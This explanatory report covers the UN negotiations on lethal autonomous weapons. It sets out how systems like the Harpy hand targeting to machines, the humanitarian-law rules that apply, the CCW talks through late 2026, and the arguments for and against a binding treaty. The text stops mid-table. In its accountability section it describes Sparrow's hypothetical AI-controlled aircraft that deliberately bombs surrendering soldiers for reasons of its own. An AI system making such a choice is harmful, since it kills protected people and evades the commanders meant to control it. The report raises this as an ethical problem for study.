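# Negotiating International Rules for Handing Lethal Decisions to Machines

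## What is handed over, and which law and treaty already apply

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without anyone intervening. UN documents usually use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Since 2014 states have argued about whether such weapons need their own rules, mostly in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They agree that the existing law of war applies, but disagree about what a person must still decide and whether new rules should be legally binding. The latest conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal form open, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

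### A search for radars, step by step

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a loitering munition for destroying enemy air-defence radars. A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The first loitering munitions appeared in the 1980s.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces how such a search runs. Before launch, people choose the area in which the munition may attack, load the route or satellite coordinates that will take it there, and set which types of radar count as targets. They can also rank those types. On arrival, the munition switches on a seeker to detect radar emissions, and software identifies the radar by comparing its signal with the stored types. The munition then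 selects a target using preset rules. These determine which radar comes first if several are transmitting, and the munition moves on to a secondary type if the preferred one does not turn up. It engages the target by diving into it and exploding. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find nothing.

Nobody looks at the target radar between the Harpy's launch and its impact. The manufacturer's sales brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), advertises the Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

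An army can run a similar search with people much more involved. Under remote control, the munition sends pictures to an operator, who works out what they show, picks a target and orders the dive. Most of the loitering munitions in SIPRI's survey worked by remote control; SIPRI found only four operational models, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack a target on their own. The Harop, an upgrade of the Harpy, also has a supervised mode. Its cameras and infrared sensors search for predefined types of target while an operator watches. The operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, after which the munition destroys itself, resumes circling or, in some cases, flies home.

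| Stage | Remote control | Supervised autonomy | Full handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator watches the sensor feed | Sensors find a possible target; operator watches | Sensors find a possible target; nobody watches |
| Identification | Operator decides what the object is | Software matches it to a stored type; operator can check | Software matches it to a stored type |
| Selection | Operator picks the target | Software picks; operator can reject | Software picks by preset priorities |
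| Engagement | Operator orders the strike | Weapon strikes unless the operator stops it | Weapon strikes |

The handoff is the point at which people stop deciding on individual attacks and the machine's programmed criteria take over. With the Harpy, this happens at launch. Under supervision, the machine can strike without approval, but an operator can still stop it if the data link holds and they notice the mistake in time. In a full handoff, the last things people choose are the area, the duration and the kinds of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

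Diplomats use the term "critical functions" for identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it has autonomy in these functions. A missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by an officer does not qualify, because only its navigation and homing are autonomous. Software that recommends targets to a commander does not qualify either, even if the commander relies on it heavily. Weapons that look alike can fall on different sides of the definition. SIPRI counted the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile among the few guided munitions with some autonomy in selecting targets, because its crew can assign it an area to search for armoured vehicles without specifying a particular vehicle.

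### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomy often describe these arrangements by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, terms that Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, defined in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and apply force only on a human command, and on the loop if a human oversees the weapon and can override it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon selects targets and applies force without any human input.

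Writers disagree about when a human is "in" the loop and when a human is "on" it. Under the Human Rights Watch test, an operator who presses a button to approve a target that the software has found is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire without the command. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), a study of 24 such weapons, puts the same operator on the loop and reserves "in" for people who deliberate about a specific target or choose from a list. SIPRI calls the Harop's supervised mode "human-in-the-loop", although an operator who watches and can abort sounds more like a human on the loop. Listeners therefore learn rather little from an assurance that a weapon keeps a human in the loop unless the speaker explains what the human does.

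The label sometimes depends on a weapon's setting rather than its model. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can detect a human-sized target up to 3 kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step alone, from the spoken warning to the shot. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM built in three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and give the firing command by hand. In the second, the operator supervises and can override the gun. In the third, nobody supervises in real time. When SIPRI published its survey in 2017, DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the first mode.

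It is harder to establish how often armed forces use the last setting. Azerbaijan struck six Armenian targets with the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with an operator in the loop. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* concluded that the autonomous targeting capabilities of loitering munitions appeared to be only latent, and that the release of force still required human authorisation. This fits much of the known practice but is hard to reconcile with the original Harpy, which SIPRI says operates in complete autonomy. IAI also sells a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. A sales brochure is decent evidence of what a company offers armies but weak evidence of how they behave in combat. A News noted after the 2026 conference that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved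 in an individual attack.

### What the weapon matches, and why it need not use AI

A weapon that performs the critical functions uses a target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. An earlier ICRC statement, *Autonomous weapons*, calls the profile a "generalized approximation of a type of target". These approximations are often crude. The recognition software in SIPRI's survey identified tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound, and it ignored anything that did not match. Bad weather and cluttered backgrounds considerably raised the rate of false detections.

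This method works well for military radars, which are large and emit a signal that reveals them, but not for people. The sentry guns that SIPRI examined recognised people by heat and movement and could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. One retired model could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and SIPRI knew of no other system that could.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel mine's target profile is a certain weight on a pressure plate, and the handoff happens when a soldier arms the mine and walks away. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, likewise says AI can extend autonomy but is not required for it, and gives mines, missile defences and sentry systems as examples of weapons with autonomous functions.

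Militaries often hand targeting decisions to machines for speed. In 2017 SIPRI counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. Most of the 49 defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Some tanks, for example, carry an active protection system, which fires at approaching missiles. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. To stop one launched from 10 metres, the system would have to react in half a millisecond, which is too fast for a crew to approve the shot.

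AI makes it harder to foresee what a weapon will do. When SIPRI wrote, developers used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, partly because nobody could be sure how a trained system would respond to inputs unlike its training data. According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, AI is now being rapidly integrated into targeting. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after activation, so that they apply force in circumstances their users did not foresee. By contrast, a Harpy's user can know in advance what signal it will respond to, although it may hit the wrong radar.

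### The law that governs every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, as the CCW's parties reaffirmed in 2019, although it has no article specifically about them. Three IHL rules apply to every attack.

- Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
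- Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions in attack are duties on those who plan or decide upon it. They must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

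The Harpy can satisfy distinction more easily than proportionality. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, and its status is unlikely to change while the munition circles, whereas a lorry or a house is a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, and that use can end within minutes. Proportionality is harder even with a radar, because the seeker detects the radar's emissions but not the people living nearby. SIPRI found that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. Whoever launches the munition must therefore judge proportionality before launch, for every place it might strike and for as long as it stays in the air, which can be nine hours for the newer Harpy NG.

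The ICRC argues that the legal rules address human beings, so a human being must judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, the commander can make that judgment only before activation. They must therefore assess every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for foreseeable changes after activation. Nobody can do that unless tight limits on targets, area and time keep the number of possible outcomes small.

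Part of the argument is about what counts as one attack. If a weapon can strike several times, a lawyer might treat the whole mission as a single attack or each strike as a separate one, and might say an attack starts when the weapon is activated or when a target triggers it. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ. If the whole mission counts as one attack, a commander could try to justify heavy civilian harm at one site by the advantage gained at all of them. The CCW's amended mine protocol gives the ICRC's position some support because, from the moment a mine is laid, it applies several rules that usually apply to attacks.

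In 2019 the states in the CCW's expert group agreed that human judgement is essential to the lawful use of autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the talks. That wording leaves open how specific the judgement must be and how long before the strike a person may make it.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewers need to know how reliably the sensors and software match the profile in the conditions the weapon will meet. The ICRC regards an autonomous weapon as indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already unlawful, if its users cannot understand, predict or explain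 what it will do. However, Article 36 does not prescribe a method of review or require a state to publish the result.

The United States, Israel and India, among other states, have never joined the Protocol. The ICRC still considers them bound by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which it treats as customary law that applies even to states outside the treaty. It also reads the general obligation to respect IHL as requiring states to check that their weapons can comply. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, Watts explains that the United States has its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets review requirements for weapons with autonomous functions.

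### The treaty under which states negotiate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions and whose attached protocols set the rules for particular weapons. States adopted it in 1980, it entered into force in 1983, and 128 states are now parties. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state has to accept at least two protocols to join and can decline the others. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

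Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. They meet regularly and hold a larger review conference about every five years, most recently in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German press report on the 2021 conference, describes how Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits and the conference sent the matter back to the experts. The Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule.

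The talks on autonomous weapons have run as follows:

- 2014–2016: Experts hold three informal meetings.
- 2016: The Fifth Review Conference creates a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties.
- November 2017: The GGE meets for the first time.
- 2019: The CCW's parties endorse guiding principles.
- December 2021: The Sixth Review Conference returns the matter to the GGE.
- 2023: The parties ask the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its legal nature.
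- 2024–2026: The GGE works through its chair's successive drafts, the "rolling text", and agrees on elements.
- 21 November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference gives the GGE 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form.

Supporters of a binding treaty, including the ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Opponents of new obligations, notably the United States, say existing IHL is adequate and would add at most voluntary guidance on how to apply it. A third approach is for rival powers to agree on measures such as notifications, hotlines and codes of conduct, to keep an accident or a misread signal from starting a wider fight.

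## The case for a binding treaty that bans some systems and limits the rest

The countries and campaigners who support a treaty want to ban the autonomous weapons they find unacceptable and limit how armies use all the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Supporters disagree over which weapons to ban, and the ICRC has drafted the most exact proposal.

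### Two bans, and limits on everything else

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, and autonomous weapons that target people. Since 2021 it has also asked for limits on the rest. These would restrict the kinds of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which an army may use the weapon. They would also require enough human supervision for a person to step in and switch it off. In August 2026, before the expert group's last session, the ICRC put parts of this position into treaty language in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

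The argument for banning unpredictable weapons starts from existing law, since a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. The chair's July 2026 draft forbade the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". The ICRC wanted to keep this clause. It said the clause reflects the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, which would mean that the ban adds little new law.

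It also leaves open how much foresight is enough. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path a shooter can predict. Most weapons are less predictable than a bullet but not completely unpredictable. The July draft gave testers a firmer standard by also requiring an autonomous weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The experts removed those words in September after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, as Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

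Banning autonomous weapons that target people would create new law. The ICRC's proposed paragraph covers any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an army could use such a weapon without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch (2021) explains that sensors have difficulty identifying fighters who wear no uniform and hide among civilians, because telling them apart can depend on tone of voice, facial expression or local custom. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt the technology. Human rights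 law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and no target profile includes a judgment about whether that point has been reached.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC's August proposal was a single line: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." This would rule out using them against objects that become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a time and goes back to carrying civilians before the strike; the bus looks the same to a sensor in both cases.

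Under this limit, an army could still send a Harpy after radars or let a ship's guns fire at incoming missiles. It could not send a munition to search on its own for civilian lorries the enemy had pressed into service or houses it was using as command posts. Armies fight over many such objects, so they would give up some military advantage by accepting the limit. The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 included the limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC wanted it restored, together with the ban on targeting people, so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

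### Where supporters ask for more or less

Human Rights Watch, writing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, wants to ban every weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without "meaningful human control". Depending on how negotiators define control, this could be broader than a ban on unpredictable weapons. It could cover the Harpy, for example, which is fairly predictable but unsupervised. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban the production of forbidden weapons, while the ICRC mentions only development and use in its paragraph.

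Several governments took similarly broad positions in 2021. A group of ten that included Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine wanted to ban all fully autonomous weapons, all that target people, and all that lack sufficient predictability or oversight. Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed banning weapons that make life-and-death decisions, that leave nobody responsible, or that are too complex for a person to explain.

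Support for banning unpredictable weapons is wider. At a General Assembly meeting in May 2025, which 96 countries attended, most of the states calling for a treaty advocated a strict ban on them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres once took a similar position. His first joint appeal with the ICRC's president called for a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and restrictions on all other types, according to Human Rights Watch's summary in *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). By August 2026 the UN and the ICRC were asking for both bans, as JURIST reported in *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

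In a proposal for the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate and left any bans or limits to the negotiators. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, an expert group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. It would build on the elements that the experts had agreed in September. A rival draft mandate from the chair of the conference committee provided for 30 days of talks and a deadline of 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

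In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the chair's draft, though unfinished, a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Even after that month's deletions, the delegate considered the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations and said another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

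Campaigners accepted the same sequence. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the experts in her statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that a ban on targeting people "can wait for negotiations". Stop Killer Robots also wanted negotiators to add the ban later, and thought one year was enough for the negotiations. Deferring the ban is a gamble. A government that would never accept it as a condition of talks might still join them, but the talks would begin from a text without the ban, among states that had just removed milder provisions.

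### Death by algorithm

Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, insists that a machine must never decide "whether a human being survives or dies", as Common Dreams reported in *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. The philosophical version that Human Rights Watch relies on comes from the scholar Peter Asaro. Applied to weapons that target people, it runs as follows:

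1. To respect the dignity of a person they kill, whoever makes the decision must recognise that person as human, understand what the loss of a life means, and conclude after reflection that the killing is justified.
2. A machine can do none of this.
3. An autonomous weapon leaves it to a machine to decide which person dies.
4. Killing people with such a weapon therefore violates their dignity, even if the law permits the attack.

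Better engineering would not resolve the objection, which is about how the decision is made and who makes it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, makes this point in KPBS's *Killer robots*, calling the matter "a moral red line". Opponents of a treaty often claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, which would not resolve the objection either. But anyone who holds this objection must be ready to forgo such weapons even if they killed fewer innocent people.

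The third premise is the easiest to attack because a person still activates the weapon. A commander may have thought hard about killing the soldiers holding a hill before releasing a munition over it. Gunners also shell places where they cannot see anyone, and few people say this violates the dignity of the soldiers killed. Supporters can answer that the gunner at least chooses the place and time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither. That distinction is fair, but it is a matter of degree. It counts heavily against a weapon that roams a province for a week, but much less against one that watches a single trench for ten minutes.

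Critics also object that the argument proves too much, because mines kill without deliberation too and would have to be condemned on the same grounds. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch can accept that conclusion. The ICRC already classes mines as crude autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign that led to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The objection is more awkward for a government that denounces killer robots but keeps anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines raise a separate problem, since a bus can set off a mine intended for a tank. Whether a treaty would cover them depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon.

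The dignity argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down an incoming missile, because the missile has nobody on board. Tanks, warships and most radars, however, have crews. The ICRC's proposals would still allow an autonomous munition to attack tanks, because its target profile represents a vehicle. The people inside would die without anyone having considered them individually, so by Asaro's test they have the same complaint as an infantryman attacked by an autonomous weapon.

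Dignity alone therefore cannot explain where the ICRC draws its line. Risk is part of the explanation, because software can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can recognise a combatant, and civilians seldom travel in tanks. Supporters could add a narrower moral principle, that nobody should turn a human being into a pattern for a sensor to match. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST came close to this in saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The narrower principle fits the proposed ban, though it is harder to say why it should matter to a tank crew whether the sensor matched them or their tank. The moral argument is strongest against weapons that target people, but applied in full it would also rule out attacks that the ICRC is willing to permit.

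Human Rights Watch uses the Martens Clause to link the moral objection with the law. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects civilians and combatants under custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch cites opinion surveys and appeals by Nobel laureates, faith leaders and AI experts as evidence of the public conscience. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, and it works better as a reason for states to write a rule. The experts' final report is of little help here because it no longer mentions ethical considerations.

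### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the accountability argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots*, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow asked who would be to blame.

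His argument begins with the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is justly responsible for the deaths in it. He thought we owe this even to our enemies, because killing them with nobody answerable treats their lives as worthless. He then considered three candidates for who might be responsible.

- The programmers may have warned that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the blame moves to whoever used it anyway. And if the machine learns from experience and makes its own choices, it will do things that its makers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
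- The commander gave the order to deploy. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less that order determines what happens, and the less fair it is to blame the person who gave it.
- The machine made the choice, but we cannot punish it in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

If none of the three is responsible, the condition is not met and it is wrong to use the weapon. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not responsible enough to be blamed.

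The argument applies only to machines with a good deal of independence. If a Harpy dives on the wrong radar, the people who chose its search area and loaded its list of signals are obvious candidates for blame. Sparrow's problem becomes serious with systems that learn or change their behaviour after activation, which worry the ICRC most.

Defenders of existing law reply that the commander and the state remain responsible whatever the machine does. The ICRC agrees with them on the law, and Hinds told KPBS that the commander "remains accountable" and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation. Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation where the case demands it. Unpredictability does not excuse anyone either. A soldier who fires into fog without knowing who is there is at fault for firing, whoever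 the bullet hits, and so is an officer who releases a weapon they do not understand.

The rejoinder is that criminal courts usually require more than this. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to bring about the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If an officer activates a weapon that passed its tests and it kills the passengers of a bus, the officer neither intended to attack civilians nor knew that it would happen. Command responsibility does not solve the problem, because it makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, and a weapon commits no crime. The outcome depends partly on the court, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for some unlawful attacks. Holding the state responsible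 may bring compensation, but it does not identify a guilty person. Human Rights Watch considers this a failure to fulfill the victims' right to a remedy.

Autonomy widens the accountability gap but does not create it. If an ordinary missile's guidance fails and it hits a house, usually nobody goes to prison either. The reply that commanders can be held responsible also works only if they had a fair chance to foresee what the weapon would do. A treaty could address this by making it an offence to use a weapon without understanding its effects, so that ignorance would no longer excuse the officer. The accountability argument therefore strongly supports the ban on unpredictable weapons and duties of human control. It supports the ban on targeting people much less, since a commander can be just as blameless or as guilty when the machine strikes a vehicle.

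### Armed groups, and the value of a clear rule

Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons are cheap enough to pass from armies to people who will use them worse, as other weapons have, and that states should therefore stop developing those that target people before they spread. The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify them and that criminals and terrorists may use them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a similar warning from the UN human rights office before the November conference. Türk argues that the right to life requires states to keep lethal weapons out of unauthorised hands, and that the most effective way to do this is to ban developing or deploying autonomous weapons that target people.

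How much a ban would help depends on where armed groups get their weapons. If they capture them, buy them or receive them from a sponsor, fewer state programmes would mean fewer weapons to obtain. But Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said in a KPBS report that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy "or even to create", including for individuals and criminal groups. A treaty between governments does little about weapons that people can assemble from commercial parts. Such a treaty would also need national criminal laws and controls on components, and the seven-state proposal specified neither.

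One argument for a treaty is legal certainty. All governments, including those that oppose a treaty, agree that IHL applies, but they disagree about what it permits. One state may therefore build and use a weapon that another considers unlawful, and both can claim to be following the same rules. Austria said in 2021 that only binding rules on what is unacceptable, and on what is acceptable within limits, would end the ambiguity. In 2026 its delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks.

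A binding treaty creates certainty only if its wording is precise. A protocol that forbids using autonomous weapons in breach of IHL would not settle governments' disagreement about what IHL requires. With the limit to military objectives by nature, an engineer would know which targets to leave out of a weapon's library. States outside the treaty could keep their own interpretations, but Human Rights Watch expects a treaty to influence them too, as it says the cluster munitions treaty influenced the United States.

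### What supporters concede

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. It acknowledges that armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often with a person supervising, and its proposals would allow much of this use to continue. It also says that attacking an object that is military by nature carries a significantly lower risk of hitting something civilian.

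Activists who support a treaty told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely adopted. Stop Killer Robots is more definite that such weapons have been deployed in Ukraine. If their use is still limited, the case for a treaty depends heavily on forecasts, but a weapon is also easier to ban before armies rely on it.

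Supporters of a treaty are prepared to go ahead without some of the states that matter most. Stop Killer Robots argues that if some states refuse, those that "still value international law" must make the rules anyway, in any forum available. Such a treaty might set a standard, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. The ICRC accepts that existing law "already restricts the development and use of autonomous weapons", but argues that it does not answer every question. India, Russia and the United States conclude from the same law that no new treaty is needed.

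## The case for existing law and voluntary guidance

The United States, Russia, Turkey, India and Israel agree that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and none of them wants to negotiate a binding treaty now. The United States wants written guidance on how to apply the law, while Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey insists that the text agreed in September 2026 creates no new standards, and India wants more time for discussion.

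### What each government wants

The American legal view has barely changed since the expert group first met. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding instrument, because states disagreed on basic issues.

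The United States nevertheless proposed a set of principles and good practices with five allies in 2022. In 2023 it submitted Draft Articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by the 2024 version, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The Draft Articles borrow the two-tier structure that treaty supporters favour, but both tiers restate IHL. The United States summarised them for the UN Secretary-General in its submission on *Resolution 78/241 "Lethal autonomous weapons systems"*. The first tier says that nobody may design an autonomous weapon to:

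- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- conduct engagements that would "invariably" cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage;
- conduct engagements for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

Few real weapons would fall under these bans. No government admits to designing a weapon to kill civilians, and because of the word "invariably", the bans would not cover a weapon that causes excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten. The second tier covers use and requires more of commanders, who may rely on a machine to identify, select or engage targets only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives the commander had and how urgent the situation was.

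A senior diplomat told Reuters in September that the American position had hardened during 2026. Two diplomats said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

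Russia favors fewer written rules. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. Under this approach, all states could endorse human control without agreeing on what it requires.

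Hours before the group of experts adopted its final report, the Turkish delegate put Turkey's understanding of the text on record, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. Turkey takes the word "must" in the report to refer only to duties that a state already has. In its view, the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require a person to control the weapon directly at every moment. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it denied that accepting the report meant accepting the protocol's provisions as customary law. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

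India was warmer about the report, which it called "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". It wanted the group to go on deliberating and to give states a place to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Its main concern was that no framework should impede legitimate research or stigmatise emerging technologies. It also asked other delegations to remember that states face different security realities.

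Israel, where the Harpy's manufacturer is based, also argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Reports conflict on where some American allies stand. The Guardian listed France and Germany among the powers that resisted a binding law, while NPR counted them among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for one. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* notes the conflict but does not resolve it. A proposal from the two countries and Britain may explain it. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that the three wanted to negotiate an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The November conference agreed to something close to this.

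### Washington's proposal of November 2026

In a working paper submitted on 4 November, twelve days before the conference opened, the United States asked for five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Newsweek reported the paper's arguments, and Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* carried the report in Bulgarian.

One of the paper's arguments is that states can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology and military practice change. A government can revise guidance without waiting for others to ratify an amendment. But the expert group spent three years and 30 days of formal meetings on its non-binding elements, and Washington wanted five more years to develop them, whereas the conference chair had proposed two years for a binding protocol. Most of the delay seems to come from the need for consensus, which slows voluntary texts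 too. In September, the American delegate justified the longer schedule by saying that an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work, perhaps in specialised subgroups.

The paper also warns that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratify it and states that do not. In a joint operation, one ally might be free to launch a munition that another could not. This is a real drawback, but states already operate under this kind of division. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, while most NATO members have. Voluntary guidance would not remove the division either, since only some armies would follow it.

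Finally, the paper says nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the CCW's usual grounds for restricting a weapon. This is right about the category as a whole. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea is not indiscriminate, and the ICRC does not claim that it is. The argument is much weaker against the narrower ban on unpredictable weapons, because a user who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a lawful target. The lack of an official finding also doesn't prove much, because the CCW decides by consensus and the United States could block such a finding.

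### How American policy governs a handoff

Washington offers its own rules as a model of what a state can do without a treaty. The United States (2018) told the expert group that the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, after a working group had studied the Pentagon's past use of autonomy. One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to hit. The January 2023 version also includes unacceptable collateral damage in this definition.

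The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If it loses its data link, it must not select new targets on its own.

Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Several kinds of weapon are exempt.

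| Weapon and use | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
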